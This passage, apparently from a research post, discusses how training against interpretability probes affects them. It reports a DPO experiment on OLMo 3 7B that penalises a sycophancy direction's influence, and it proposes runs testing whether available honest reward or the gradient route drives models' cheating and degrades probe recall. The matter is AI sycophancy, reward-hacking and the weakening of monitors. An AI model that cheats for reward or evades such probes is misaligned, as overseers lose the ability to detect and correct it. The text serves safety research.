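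Another experiment by Fel and colleagues suggests that gradients do less damage when they target how a model uses a concept instead of whether the concept is present. They trained OLMo 3 7B with DPO on preference data that normally makes it more likely to give in when a user disputes its answer. They added a penalty on how strongly a direction for sycophancy, or excessive agreement, influenced the model's preference between two replies. The model improved almost as much as usual on general tests without becoming more sycophantic. The original direction's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe still detected sycophancy perfectly. This penalty can fall to zero while the model still represents sycophancy, as long as the concept doesn't affect its preference. A penalty on the probe's score doesn't allow this, so the result doesn't show that ordinary attached scores are safe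 when an honest alternative exists.

Researchers could separate the two influences by training models on Wong and colleagues' easy and hard problems with the same probe, attaching its score in half of the runs and detaching it in the other half. If the chance to earn reward honestly determines how much models cheat, and the route determines damage to the probe, easier problems should reduce cheating in both halves, while the probe's recall on stored cheating answers should fall mainly in the attached runs. If recall also fell in the detached runs, but only on the hard problems, the balance of rewards would explain more of the damage than the current comparisons suggest.
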